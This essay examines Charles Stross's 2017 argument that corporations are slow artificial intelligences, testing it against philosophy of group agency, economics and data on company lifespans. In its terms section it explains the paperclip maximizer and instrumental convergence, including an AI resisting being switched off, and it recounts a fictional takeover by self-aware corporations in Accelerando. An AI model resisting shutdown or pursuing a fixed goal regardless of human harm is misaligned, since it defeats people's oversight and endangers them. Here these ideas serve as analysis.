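# Charles Stross's argument that corporations are slow artificial intelligences

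## The 2017 talk and where the idea came from

Charles Stross is a British science fiction writer who lives in Edinburgh. He has degrees in pharmacy and computer science and has worked as a pharmacist, a programmer and a journalist. Much of his fiction is about the near future and how software, markets and company law might affect each other then.

In December 2017 Stross gave a keynote in Leipzig at the 34th Chaos Communication Congress, the annual gathering of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. To explain why the future had become so hard to predict, he argued that artificial intelligence has existed for centuries in the form of the "very old, very slow AIs" that we call corporations. A slow AI in this sense is an artificial agent that works through people and paperwork, at the speed of human institutions. Stross added that such agents already behave like the runaway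 machine in debates about AI risk, and that Elon Musk, who fears that machine, fails to recognize it in his own companies.

The argument exists in two versions, a talk and an essay. The talk survives as a video and a transcript, with a short question session at the end. Stross posted the essay, *Dude, you broke the future!* (2017), on his blog at the turn of the year. The two versions have the same structure and share most of their sentences, but they differ importantly on what kind of goal a company has.

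### Terms

A company is a legal person, which means the law lets it own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. It owes its own debts, and its shareholders usually aren't liable for them.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from writing about AI. The singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving AI changes the world faster than people can follow. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, about an AI that pursues one fixed goal, such as making paperclips, regardless of the harm to people. In Stross's version, the machine can improve itself but cannot change its goal, so it ends up trying to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. The machine has no malice toward people, but they are in danger because they live where the metal is.

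The thought experiment relies on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means to something else. If someone buys a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, because almost any project goes better with more resources and fails if the agent is destroyed. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to prove theorems would both have a reason to gather computers and to resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

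### The argument in steps

1. The singularity is no guide to what is coming. Stross had written novels about it, but he calls transhumanism, the movement that looks forward to it, a Christian heresy in new clothes. Its story needs a miracle at several points, and he traces its ancestry to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fyodorov. He saw little sign in 2017 of human-like, self-directed AI. He saw self-optimizing tools, about as much like a human mind as a Boeing 737 is like a seagull.

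2. History is a better guide. Personal memory reaches back less than a century, and societies tend to repeat their big mistakes every seventy to a hundred years, once the people who remember the last one have died. Written records show patterns over longer spans, and anyone can check whether those patterns still hold.

3. The most striking novelty in the last few centuries of that record is artificial intelligence, which arose no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844, as the corporation.

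4. Corporations have goals and act on them. They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they have a life cycle: a typical company on the S&P 500 index of large American firms lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts under 20 now. They swallow one another. Stross compares them to hives of bees or ants, since a company keeps each employee only as long as that person does the assigned task, and can shed even a chief executive who damages it.

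5. Whatever a company makes, it shares one goal with every other company, which is to bring in money. Stross separates the overt goal, what a company says it is for, from this implicit goal, which it must pursue or die. On his telling Tesla is a battery maximizer and SpaceX an orbital payload maximizer, and both rest on a design that maximizes the return to shareholders.

6. Governments restrain these agents through regulation, which works badly against companies that lobby and bribe, and will work worse against AI that changes faster than law can.

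In 1844 the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which set up a register and let any legal person create a company by paying a fee. Before that, as Stross told the audience in Leipzig, founders needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. The idea of the company as an artificial person was older than the Act. Stross quoted the lawyer Stewart Kyd, who in the 1790s defined a corporation as many individuals united into one body, with "perpetual succession under an artificial form" and the capacity to act in several respects as an individual. He then asked the audience whether that sounded like a piece of software.

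Stross doesn't explain the date 1553 in either version. He most likely means the company of London merchants that sent ships that year to look for a north-east passage to China. It received a charter in 1555 and became the Muscovy Company, which historians often count as the first major English joint-stock company. If so, the date marks the pooling of many investors' capital in one trading venture, not the birth of the corporation as a legal person. English towns, colleges and guilds had legal personhood long before, and Kyd's definition fits an Oxford college as well as a trading company. The starting date therefore depends on which feature makes a corporation an AI. If legal personhood is enough, AI dates from the Middle Ages. Stross seems to require both personhood and the pursuit of money, though he never quite says so.

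The two versions diverge at the fifth step. In the talk, Stross says only that companies have a common implicit goal, revenue, and that they generally reach it by pursuing their overt one. In the essay, he adds that companies are "subject to instrumental convergence". Making money is an instrumental goal as vital to them as breathing is to mammals, and without it they will fail to reach their final goal, whatever that may be. This makes the argument more precise but also raises a difficulty. Making paperclips is the paperclip machine's *final* goal, and the machine is frightening because it has no other. Revenue, on the essay's account, is a means, yet Stross calls it the companies' "paperclip-maximizer goal" in the same passage. A little later he grants that existing AIs, unlike the naive picture of the maximizer, have several agendas at once, including the overt goal, profit, expansion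 into new areas and the wishes of whoever is in charge at the time. This large concession leaves open in what sense a company maximizes anything.

Stross describes two ways regulation fails. One is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. His example is Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon, who as head of the US Federal Communications Commission had just voted to abolish the net neutrality rules that bound companies like it. Stross attributes this to the need for expertise rather than to simple corruption. A government that wants to regulate a complicated technology has to hire people who understand it, and most of those people come from the industry.

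Regulatory lag means that rules arrive after the technology has moved on. The European Union's requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, would have made sense in the mid-1990s but took effect in 2011, when trackers had other methods. Tim Berners-Lee remarked in 1995 that the web went through five years of change in every calendar year, and Stross uses this to calculate that the rule came the equivalent of nearly a century late. (Fifteen to eighteen years times five gives 75 to 90, so the figure is fair if the multiplier holds for the whole period.) He also mentions Uber, which had spread across the world in the eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi firm. His longest example is the car industry, where regulation has both succeeded and failed.

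Stross then turns to software. He says the new AIs have inherited the aims of the old ones because the builders of the public web chose in the mid-1990s to fund it with advertising. In his view, advertising is a slow AI because it is an industry, and its goal is to maximize its hold on human attention. He warns of four applications of machine learning: propaganda aimed at individual voters, fake video, apps tuned to be addictive, and an imagined game that uses location data to reward players for attacking people in the street. In the closing lines, he says the game's maker is a paperclip maximizer ("and you are the paper") rather than a hostile state or an extremist group.

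When a listener asked whether corporations were literally AIs or only figuratively, Stross answered "Almost literally." He told the audience that he had no answer to the problem of regulating new technologies and only wanted to flag it, and in the essay he calls the piece polemical, meant to start a discussion. It would be unfair to fault him for offering no policy, but it is fair to question his factual claims about what corporations are and what they pursue, since his warning about software depends on them.

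### Companies in *Accelerando*

Stross had been writing about corporations as artificial creatures long before his Leipzig talk. His 2005 novel *Accelerando*, assembled from stories he published between 2001 and 2004, follows one family through the singularity, an idea he later dismissed.

The hero of the second chapter, *Troubadour* (2005), is Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away and lives on what grateful people give him. Stross announces at the start that Macx is going to "set the companies free". These are companies he has created, more than sixteen thousand of them, with no employees and with computer scripts for rules. Each has three other companies as its directors and is a director of three more. Directors pass instructions to the companies below them, which pass instructions on in turn, so the whole network computes like a grid of simple cells. Macx built it to solve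 the problem of allocating resources without a market, which defeated Soviet planners, and he hopes to give it to the Italian Communists.

Gianni Vittoria, the former economics minister the plan is meant to benefit, objects to it. He says it is good that the companies need no human beings, but they must not direct human beings either, or Macx will have enslaved people to an abstract machine. Macx replies that the market is already an abstract machine, and a lousy one. Neither man clearly wins the argument, but Macx changes his plan. By the end of the chapter, the network has grown to more than a million companies. They pass the rights to a huge archive of recorded music among themselves every fifty milliseconds, too fast for any claimant to catch, and let anyone who asks copy it for free. Macx also thinks a company can serve as the legal shield that working AIs and uploaded minds (human minds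 copied into software) will need when they arrive.

This chapter mostly portrays the free company as a friend. The one exception comes near the beginning, when Macx reflects that automated corporations are immortal and so have no insight into the mortal humans they "graze on".

By *Nightfall*, the sixth chapter of *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), the tone is mainly sour. It is sometime in the 2050s, and humanity has lost its place at the top of creation to "an attack of self-aware corporations", which grew out of international business law and computing modeled on the brain. Meanwhile, Macx's daughter Amber and her crew, all uploaded minds, have traveled through an alien communications network to a colossal computer orbiting a distant star. Its builders are gone, leaving an ecology of corporations and scavengers in which legal instruments breed and waylay passing minds to use as currency. One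 of these instruments, a company in default, has disguised itself as a two-meter slug so that its creditors will take it for an extinct alien. It makes a deal with Amber's crew. The slug supplies the power for their voyage home, and they take it to a jurisdiction where Amber can rewrite company law to suit it.

On the way back, Amber and her partner Pierre try to work out what happened to the builders. In the line that matters most for Stross's later argument, Amber says that people at home give their AIs corporations to make the AIs legal entities, "but the analogy goes deeper". A sufficiently complex system for allocating scarce resources, she says, will eventually reallocate the people in its way. Perhaps intelligent life exists only as a stepping-stone in the evolution of companies, though Pierre and Amber agree that this is idle speculation.

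Later in the novel, the posthuman solar system runs on a system of exchange called Economics 2.0. It is far more efficient than money and markets, but so complicated that people can take part only if they alter their minds until little that is human remains. Marszalski notes in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* that economists of every school have assumed that an economy exists to meet the needs of biological human beings. Economics 2.0 no longer serves those needs, yet it still works perfectly well.

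The companies in *Accelerando* are software, so calling them artificial intelligences is literal. Macx starts from AI and arrives at the corporation as a legal form that a machine can take. In his 2017 Leipzig talk, Stross started from ordinary companies full of human employees and had to argue that they were AIs, an argument that is not already in the novel. The novel does already contain the fear that a system people set up to distribute resources will go on distributing them after the people have ceased to matter.

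### From aliens to AIs

Stross first made the claim about real companies in "Invaders from Mars", a blog essay of 10 December 2010. He began with the common complaint that voting changes nothing. In Frase's (2010) summary, posted the same day in a reply titled *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, Stross's explanation was that corporations had disempowered the public by first gaining legal personhood and then capturing the democratic process through both open and subtle bribery.

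In 2010, Stross was already describing the corporation as a hive. Workers join and leave it, and while they belong to it they subordinate their own goals to its three: growth, profitability and avoiding pain. Pain for a corporation means lawsuits, prosecution or a fall in the share price. In his account, a corporation lives about thirty years on average but could live forever, and it shows no empathy. Stross concluded that people now live in a world arranged for the benefit of "non-human entities with non-human goals", a phrase quoted in Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010), and that this amounts to the aftermath of an alien invasion.

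Stross kept most of this in his Leipzig talk seven years later, including the hive, the replaceable workers and the captured governments. But he now described corporations as AIs rather than aliens, and reduced their three aims to one.

The first change, from alien invaders to AI, suited the subject because people make corporations, as Frase had noticed at once. Nothing shows that Stross got the idea from him. In the talk, Stross said he was framing the matter in terms of AI because he was addressing a technology congress. The change also turned a metaphor about political despair into a forecast, since comparing corporations to aliens gives little basis for prediction, but if corporations are an early kind of AI, their record is evidence about later kinds.

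The second change followed from the first, since a paperclip maximizer has only one goal and the earlier creature had three. But by 2017 Stross seems to have put one goal above the others rather than given the others up. Growth reappears in the essay as "expansion into new areas", one of several agendas he attributes to existing AIs, and the avoidance of pain survives in the way companies lobby to fend off regulators.

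Within the first few comments on the essay, a reader pointed to an article by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and asked who had copied whom. Chiang's article, published on BuzzFeed that same month, compared the AI that Silicon Valley fears to Silicon Valley's own companies. Stross replied that he had come across it when he was halfway through writing the talk, that he and Chiang "think on convergent paths", and that he had been writing about the subject since 2010.

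The 2010 essay supports Stross's answer, and he could also have cited the earlier *Nightfall*. The reader who had raised the matter accepted his answer, replying that ideas want to be born and will find more than one channel. But the essay does not make Stross the originator of the idea. When Futurismic introduced the essay, "Invaders from Mars", in 2010, it remarked that he was not the first to describe the corporation as a non-human entity with alarming power. The writer Tim Maly described the corporation as an AI in a 2013 blog post, which suggests that the idea was circulating well before either Stross or Chiang brought it to a large audience. Frase went back to *Capital*, where Marx calls capital an "alien power" that dominates the worker who produces it.

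## Is a corporation an artificial intelligence?

Stross (2017) gives five reasons for calling a corporation an AI: it is artificial, the law treats it as a person, it pursues goals, it can replace its workers, and it can dismiss even its chief executive. He presents them together in one short passage, but some concern only legal standing and others concern agency, and it is hard to find one that concerns intelligence.

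Being artificial and being a legal person are matters of legal status. A state can make almost anything a legal person. *From Slaves to Synths*, by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), gives the examples of temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. A shell company with no staff and no business is as much a legal person as Toyota, while a smuggling ring can pursue its aims with great skill without being one. Personhood matters to Stross's argument because an organization that already acts as a unit can act on a much larger scale if it can own property and borrow in its own name.

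The argument depends mostly on the premise that corporations have goals and act on them, which is roughly what philosophers mean by agency, and Stross asserts it without arguing for it. The fact that workers can be replaced is weaker evidence than it seems, since a river also keeps its identity while its water changes. Turnover is evidence of agency only if the organization's aims stay the same as its people come and go. The fact that a chief executive can be removed is better evidence, because it counts against the most obvious rival view, that a company's goals are just its boss's goals. Stross's example was Harvey Weinstein, whose film company had dismissed him about two months earlier and went bankrupt the following March. But not every company can remove its chief executive. Stross's main examples of slow AIs were Elon Musk's companies, and at SpaceX Musk held most of the votes, so nobody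 could have removed him without his consent.

That leaves intelligence, the ability to work out how to reach a goal. Stross comes closest to addressing it when he remarks in the talk that a company keeps each employee only as long as that person does the job more efficiently than software would. This implies that a person and a program can do the same job, and he used the same idea when a listener asked whether he meant the comparison literally.

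### The Chinese room

Stross's answer was "Almost literally." He said that a corporation is very much the Chinese room version of an AI, a group of people in a box who take inputs and produce outputs. He saw little difference between software and a person who follows rules to assemble the output.

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following the written instructions of a computer program, while people outside slip notes in Chinese under the door. He knows no Chinese, but by matching the characters to the instructions, he sends back replies good enough to make the people outside think a Chinese speaker is in the room. According to the encyclopedia, Searle concluded that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language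 but doesn't produce real understanding. The computer, like the man in the room, only manipulates symbols by rules.

Stross took his model of an AI from a thought experiment that Searle devised to show that such a system understands nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, from weak AI, the thesis that it only simulates thought. Searle was arguing against strong AI. If Stross means by intelligence a capacity to turn inputs into outputs that serve a goal, he can accept Searle's argument and still use the thought experiment as his model, because a machine could dismantle the solar system to make paperclips without understanding what a paperclip is.

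Stross could also dispute Searle's conclusion, though that is harder. The usual objection, called the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, instructions and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the instructions, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Stross doesn't need to win this dispute, because his warning is about what corporations do and would be just as serious if they had no minds.

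The comparison has another weakness, unrelated to Searle's conclusion. Nobody inside the Chinese room understands the conversation, but an insurance company is full of people who understand insurance. A clerk who rejects a claim knows what a claim is and may well know that the rejection is unfair. Much of the intelligence in a corporation is therefore ordinary human intelligence, and the artificial part is the way the company organizes it. A reader made a similar complaint in the comments on the essay, arguing that AIs are nonhuman beings, whereas corporations are human but aren't beings.

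Stross partly conceded this, telling the listener that a company looks like an AI only "at a very abstract level", but he added that companies are automating more and more of their internal processes. That trend supports his case for present and future companies, but not his claim that AI had arrived by 1844, when clerks carried out a company's procedures.

### Tests for an artificial agent

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) made the case five years before Stross, and more carefully, in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. He starts from the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts as an agent whatever takes in information about its surroundings through sensors and changes them through actuators. Some of a corporation's knowledge, he argues, is in databases, reports and memos,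 but most is in the heads and skills of employees, including their sense of how people do things there. The corporation reasons partly through fixed business procedures, and partly when one person makes a decision and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts.

The textbook definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches on a boiler. Kuipers therefore needs some further sign that a corporation is an agent distinct from the people in it. His best example is Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. Kuipers accepts that the firing resulted from office politics among human managers, but he regards those politics as the way Apple made its decision, much as competing signals in a brain determine which neuron fires. He says the agency of a tiny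 corporation, however, is indistinguishable from that of its founders.

Kuipers would replace "legal person" with "legal agent", because he thinks it unlikely that a corporation is conscious, and without feelings such as guilt it can have no conscience. He also thinks it lacks imagination, since Jobs could envision a product that didn't exist and Apple could not. But if what employees know counts as the company's knowledge, it is unclear why what Jobs imagined doesn't count as Apple's imagination. The best answer is probably that knowledge spread across a workforce stays when any one person leaves, whereas Jobs took his imagination with him. An ability would then belong to the organization to the extent that it survives turnover, which strengthens Stross's point about replaceable workers.

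The philosopher Christian List proposes a stricter test in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), building on a theory he developed with Philip Pettit. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. To decide whether an organization really has such states, or whether people merely talk as if it did, List asks whether anyone could explain its behavior without them. A thermostat fails the test because physics explains everything it does. A crowd of pedestrians also fails. Workers on strike fail because each striker remains the agent even though they act together. Firms and states pass because economists and international relations scholars explain a great deal by treating them as rational actors. List calls this justification provisional, since better theories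 might someday explain their behavior without that assumption.

Formal results about voting are a further reason to distinguish an organization's views from those of its members. Suppose a bank's loan committee lends only if three conditions hold, and votes on each condition separately.

| | Borrower can repay | Collateral is sound | Interest covers the risk | Make the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
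| Ann | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | no |
| Committee | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes |

The committee makes a loan that every member thinks it should refuse, even though nobody has cheated or misunderstood the rules. List notes that a group that wants its conclusions to follow from its premises cannot, in general, base its view on each question only on what its members think about that question. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's view.

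List suggests that group agents are special cases of AI systems, with social instead of electronic hardware. He does not qualify the claim with "almost", as Stross does, but his conclusion depends on defining AI by cognitive capacities or agency. If any artificial agent counts as an AI, an incorporated group agent obviously does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) distinguishes collective agency from collective intelligence, which has more to do with how well a group solves problems. A company can therefore meet List's definition and still be bad at solving problems.

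Another philosopher, Kendy Hess, took up the parallel in a keynote, "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology", at the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 conference in Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*. But group agency is still disputed. In the terms reported in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), skeptics accept that a collective has "aggregated" agency, which is only the combined agency of its members, but deny that it has "conglomerated" agency of its own. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals align their intentions.

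### Who acts when a bank fails

Someone who accepts that groups can be agents can still doubt that the corporation is the agent behind the harms Stross describes. His 2010 essay about alien invaders drew two opposing replies that raise this doubt.

In the New York Times, the economist Paul Krugman disputed Stross's claim that people who join a corporation subordinate their goals to it, a claim that Cafe Hayek's *Open Letter to Charlie Stross* (2010) also singled out. Krugman argued that the obedient company man of the 1950s had given way to executives who exploit corporations to enrich themselves and often bring them down in the process. He described Lehman, AIG and Anglo-Irish as cases of kleptocrats running wild, not "immortal hive-minds at work." Futurismic quoted the passage at length.

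Frase thought the corporation was too small to be the agent. He drew on Marx's formula M–C–M′, in which someone spends money (M) to produce and circulate commodities (C) in order to end up with more money (M′), which is then spent the same way. The process has no natural stopping point. Marx called the capitalist "capital personified", and Frase argued that money itself is the agent, while capitalists and workers do what the accumulation of capital requires of them.

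A hypothetical bank pays its managers a yearly bonus based on the volume of new loans. They lend to almost anyone, profits look excellent for five years, and the bonuses grow. Then the borrowers default, the bank collapses, and the managers keep their bonuses. One way to find the agent behind the lending is to ask what would have had to change for the lending to stop.

In Krugman's view, it was the managers. The outcome served them and hardly anyone else, and anyone who expected the bank to act in the interest of its own survival would have been wrong. His view also explains what the corporate form was for. The economist John Kay says of the South Sea Bubble, the speculative mania of 1720, that limited liability let greedy or incompetent people keep the gains and pass on the losses. A Futurismic reader compared the corporation to a car and said that the driver should go to prison after a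 crash.

Stross would expect new managers to lend just as recklessly under the same bonus scheme. He would have a point, because ten thousand bad loans are the work of loan officers rather than a few greedy people at the top, and most of those officers may only want to meet their targets and keep their jobs. But on this account the bank is more a badly built agent than a ruthless one, because its parts worked together toward a goal that destroyed it.

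Frase would say that a different bank would have done the same. A cautious competitor would have reported lower profits through the good years, and its shareholders would have moved their money or demanded the same policy. This view explains better than the other two why many banks make the same mistake at once. Capital, however, fails List's test. Like natural selection, it exerts pressure without being an agent. It has no beliefs apart from those of the investors and firms that hold it, no procedure for revising them, and no way to act except through its holders.

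For this bank, Krugman is mostly right. The managers' interests predict what happened better than the bank's interests do, which by List's standard of explanation is a reason to call the managers the agents. But this doesn't show that Krugman is right about corporations in general. Managers can loot only what an organization has already built up, and in an ordinary year at an ordinary company their private wishes explain rather little of what tens of thousands of employees do. By 2017 Stross had moved some way toward Krugman's view. The essay lists, among the agendas of existing AIs, the desires of "whoever is currently in the driver's seat", which is close to the metaphor that Futurismic's reader had used against Stross. Whether a given corporation is a slow AI or a tool of the people running it is therefore a factual question about that corporation, and the answer depends a good deal on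 whether anyone inside can dismiss those people.

### Tracing decisions to people

Chesterman distinguishes corporations from AI for a different reason. He opposes legal personhood for AI systems, which some people defend by analogy with companies. He thinks the analogy fails because corporations are made up of human beings, and their decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. An AI's actions may be opaque even to the people who made it. He worries that those people would use the AI's legal personhood to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car, which owns nothing, should pay the damages.

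A defender of Stross could reply by citing the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List explains that contributing to an outcome is not the same as being responsible for it. Members bear responsibility if they knowingly carried out the organization's action, authorized it or designed the structure behind it, and even their combined responsibility may not match the harm. The law partly allows for this, since a corporation can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even when nobody knows which employee it was, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out. And an investigator looking for the people behind the committee's bad loan would find that Ann, Ben and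 Carla had all been against it.

People have long hidden behind corporations too. Kuipers notes how easily people set up dummy corporations to shield whoever is responsible, and Chesterman himself grants that company law already struggles with the moral hazards of limited liability.

These replies answer Chesterman well on blame but less well on explanation. The ferry inquiry found no one whose fault matched the scale of the disaster, but it did establish that the ship had left harbor with its bow doors open. Investigators could read the company's memos and question its staff, who could say what they had done and why. When an AI system behaves strangely, its engineers may get no reliable explanation from anyone.

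The people in a corporation can also refuse to cooperate. A group agent, as List says, cannot act unless some of its members act, while an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. A company can replace one clerk who won't cooperate, as Stross could answer, but it can't replace everyone at once, and it still needs their cooperation for any work it hasn't automated. A commenter on the essay contrasted a "genocide app" that takes ten thousand workers to release with one that three hackers can write in a weekend.

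## Do corporations maximize as the paperclip machine does?

When Stross calls Tesla a battery maximizer and SpaceX an orbital payload maximizer, he is claiming much more than that companies are agents with goals. People can want something without wanting as much of it as possible. A dinner maximizer would never stop cooking, whereas someone who simply wants dinner stops when there is enough to eat.

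Stross's labels for Musk's companies, such as "battery maximizer" for Tesla, are wrong if taken literally. If Tesla could make far more money by giving up batteries for good, its shareholders would expect it to, whereas a true battery maximizer would refuse. Stross doesn't mean the labels quite literally, since he says the companies pursue batteries and payloads to make money. But he names three different financial goals. He writes that Musk's companies maximize the return on shareholders' investment, that companies in general maximize revenue, and, in his summary, that existing AIs seek profit.

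Maximizing revenue, profit or owners' return can lead a company to different decisions. A bakery that sells 1,000 loaves a day at $3, each costing $2 to make, has daily revenue of $3,000 and a profit of $1,000. If it cut the price to $1.90 and sold 4,000 loaves, its revenue would rise to $7,600 but it would lose $400 a day, so a revenue maximizer would cut the price and a profit maximizer wouldn't. A bakery that maximized its owners' return might close if the building were worth more as apartments. In *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, Mishra (2025) chooses profit, which is clearer. But Mishra also says Stross's analogy shows that corporations have "singular goals", though Stross had denied this.

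### Money as an end and as a means

By Stross's account in Leipzig, Tesla makes batteries to make money. In the essay, he calls money an instrumental goal, which means that Tesla makes money to make batteries.

Stross made this change quickly. Readers were sharing the essay with the new wording in the first days of January 2018, about a week after the talk. He was certainly revising the text at the time, because in it he also responds to a post that the writer Cory Doctorow had published on Boing Boing (2017) on 29 December.

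The change matters because a final goal like the paperclip machine's has no limit, whereas a means usually does. Someone who needs a train ticket buys one ticket. Stross compares companies' need for money to mammals' need to breathe, but mammals take in only the air they need. His comparison supports the claim that companies must have money, but if anything it counts against the claim that they maximize it.

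Stross could reply that an unlimited goal requires unlimited means. The paperclip machine needs unlimited metal because its goal has no limit, and a company with an unlimited final goal would need unlimited money. That is true, but whether a company needs unlimited money then depends on its final goal, which Stross describes only as "whatever it may be". A brewery that exists to make good beer for one county needs a limited amount of money, while one whose owners want the highest possible return can always use more.

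### Earning enough and earning the most

Competition might force even a company with modest aims to act like a maximizer. Stross suggests this when he says that companies that don't make money go bust or "are eaten by a bigger predator".

Suppose a firm needs to earn 1 million a year to survive. It can earn 1.2 million harmlessly, or 2 million by dumping its waste in a river. A maximizer would dump the waste. A firm that only had to survive could do either, and its choice would depend on who ran it and what they cared about.

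Now suppose that the firm's rivals all dump their waste in the river and spend the extra money on better machines and lower prices, until no firm in the industry can survive on less than 1.8 million. Managers who never wanted more than enough must then either pollute or close. An observer who saw that all the surviving firms polluted might well conclude that they were all maximizers.

The surviving firms still wouldn't quite be maximizers. If someone found a method that earned 1.85 million and did half the damage, a firm could adopt it and survive, while a maximizer would reject it to earn the last 0.15 million. But the difference shrinks as the survival threshold approaches the most that anyone can earn. Selection produces a good imitation of a maximizer when the threshold is close to that maximum, when firms that fall below it disappear quickly, and when successful methods spread. On the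 last condition, one of Stross's early commenters pointed out that corporations copy methods from one another. Another replied that they exchange information as bacteria do but can also patent it, and that a dead corporation can come back from bankruptcy.

Patents and monopolies weaken competitive pressure, which is a problem for Stross's argument. The companies that alarm him most are dominant ones, which have the most freedom to choose what to pursue. Facebook could have survived in 2017 on far less than it earned. If it went on seeking more, the wishes of its owners and managers explain that better than competition for survival does. Some people would instead cite a legal duty to maximize profit. Doctorow calls that duty a lie in his Boing Boing post, and in practice courts leave directors wide discretion over what is good for the company.

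### How long companies live

Stross reports that the lifespan of S&P 500 companies has fallen from 60 years to under 20, which is the nearest thing in the talk to evidence for strong selection. In Leipzig, but not in the essay, Stross added that the fall was "largely due to predation".

A company can drop off the S&P 500 because others have outgrown it or a private owner has bought all its shares, and then carry on for decades. Shorter stays on the index therefore show that the ranking of large companies changes faster than it used to, but they don't show that companies die younger.

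Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied how long more than 25,000 companies with shares on North American stock markets survived between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead when its sales reports stopped, and found that the risk of dying in a given year was roughly constant, whatever the company's age or line of business. At a constant death rate λ, the share of companies still alive after *t* years is e^(−λt), and half have gone after about 0.693/λ years. Including companies that were still alive in 2009, they estimate λ at 0.058 per year, which gives a half-life of 12 years. Counting only companies that both appeared and disappeared within the period gives about 7 years, but that leaves out the longest-lived. They sum up the half-life as about a decade.

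Stross was right that many companies disappear through predation. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of the deaths, against 4.5% for bankruptcy and 3.5% for liquidation, though some failures may be hidden among the 28% with other causes. But an acquired company has not necessarily failed to make money. Even Instagram, which had no revenue, sold to Facebook for a billion dollars in 2012, and its owners were presumably pleased. If being acquired can be a reward, predation doesn't reliably weed out companies that earn too little.

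The constant risk of death is also a little surprising if the market steadily removes weak companies, because those that have survived for thirty years should then be safer than new ones. This isn't decisive, since old companies may also grow rigid, which could cancel out that advantage. The study also can't show whether companies lived longer in the 1950s. Few companies in the database die before 1975, but Daepp and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the data toward survivors.

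### The car industry

Stross uses the car industry to show how far a product can reshape the world around it. Cars need fuel, which requires access to the land above the oil. Stross connects this need to the occupation of Iraq and Western support for the Saudi monarchy. Cars also bring jaywalking laws and suburbs too spread out for buses and trams. He also cites Ernest Marples, the British transport minister in the 1960s, whose reforms closed many branch railways while he owned shares in a company that built motorways. Stross concedes that the car industry on its own isn't a pure paperclip maximizer, but he sees the outline of a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem" when the oil companies, road builders, accident insurers and others are included.

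Stross says the ecosystem kills about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of its drive to sell cars. He took this fair figure from the World Health Organization (WHO), whose next estimate was 1.35 million, according to Global Highways' *Concern at worsening road safety worldwide* (2019). The WHO's latest estimate, in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), is 1.16 million deaths in 2025. The 21% is the fall since 2011 in deaths relative to population. According to iRAP's *WHO new data*, the number of deaths fell by 9% while the world added more than a billion motor vehicles.

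The car industry can sell many more vehicles while fewer people die, so its harm is not tied to its product as the paperclip machine's is. That machine endangers people because it would make paperclips from the metal they live on. Progress on road deaths is uneven, however. According to the WHO, deaths fell by 36% in its European region and rose by 17% in its African region. In the United States they climbed to more than 43,000 in 2021 before falling to about 36,600 in 2025, according to government estimates in AgriNews (2026). More than half of the people killed worldwide were walking, cycling or riding motorcycles, so most of the dead were not car buyers.

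It is hard to say what the ecosystem maximizes, and it may not maximize anything, just as a forest doesn't maximize wood. Insurers pay for crashes, so they want fewer of them. Tesla, which Stross counts as a maximizer in its own right, sells cars that don't burn oil, so it is trying to take business from oil companies in the same ecosystem. As Stross widens the example from a company to an industry and then to a set of industries, the total harm grows, but it becomes harder to identify the agent doing the maximizing.

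A company can have several agendas, as Stross concedes real ones do, and still maximize. If it always treated one new factory as worth exactly two million in profit, and had a fixed rate of exchange for everything else it wanted, it could add them all into a single score and maximize that. But a new chief executive may change every one of those rates. In this respect companies are quite unlike the paperclip machine, which is dangerous partly because it can't change its goal.

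A reader discussing Stross's essay on the community website MetaFilter made a related objection, arguing that corporations adapt to other corporations and the wider society, while the paperclip maximizer has an arbitrary goal unconnected to outside feedback. As stated, this objection is too generous to corporations. The paperclip machine would also respond to feedback about its methods, and would rebuild a factory that burned down, but it would ignore feedback about whether to make paperclips. Companies do respond to feedback about what to make, as Nokia did when it went from paper to telephones, but largely because the old product has stopped making money. Feedback easily changes a company's overt goal but has little effect on its need for money, which is roughly what Stross would predict.

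### Rules that worked and rules that came late

Stross calls regulation society's tool of choice for stopping paperclip maximizers, and he credits it with making cars safer. In the 1930s, turn signals and brakes on all four wheels were optional extras. In the 1950s, seat belts weren't standard, and he says even in the 1970s cars had no crumple zones, the parts of the car's body that fold up to absorb a crash.

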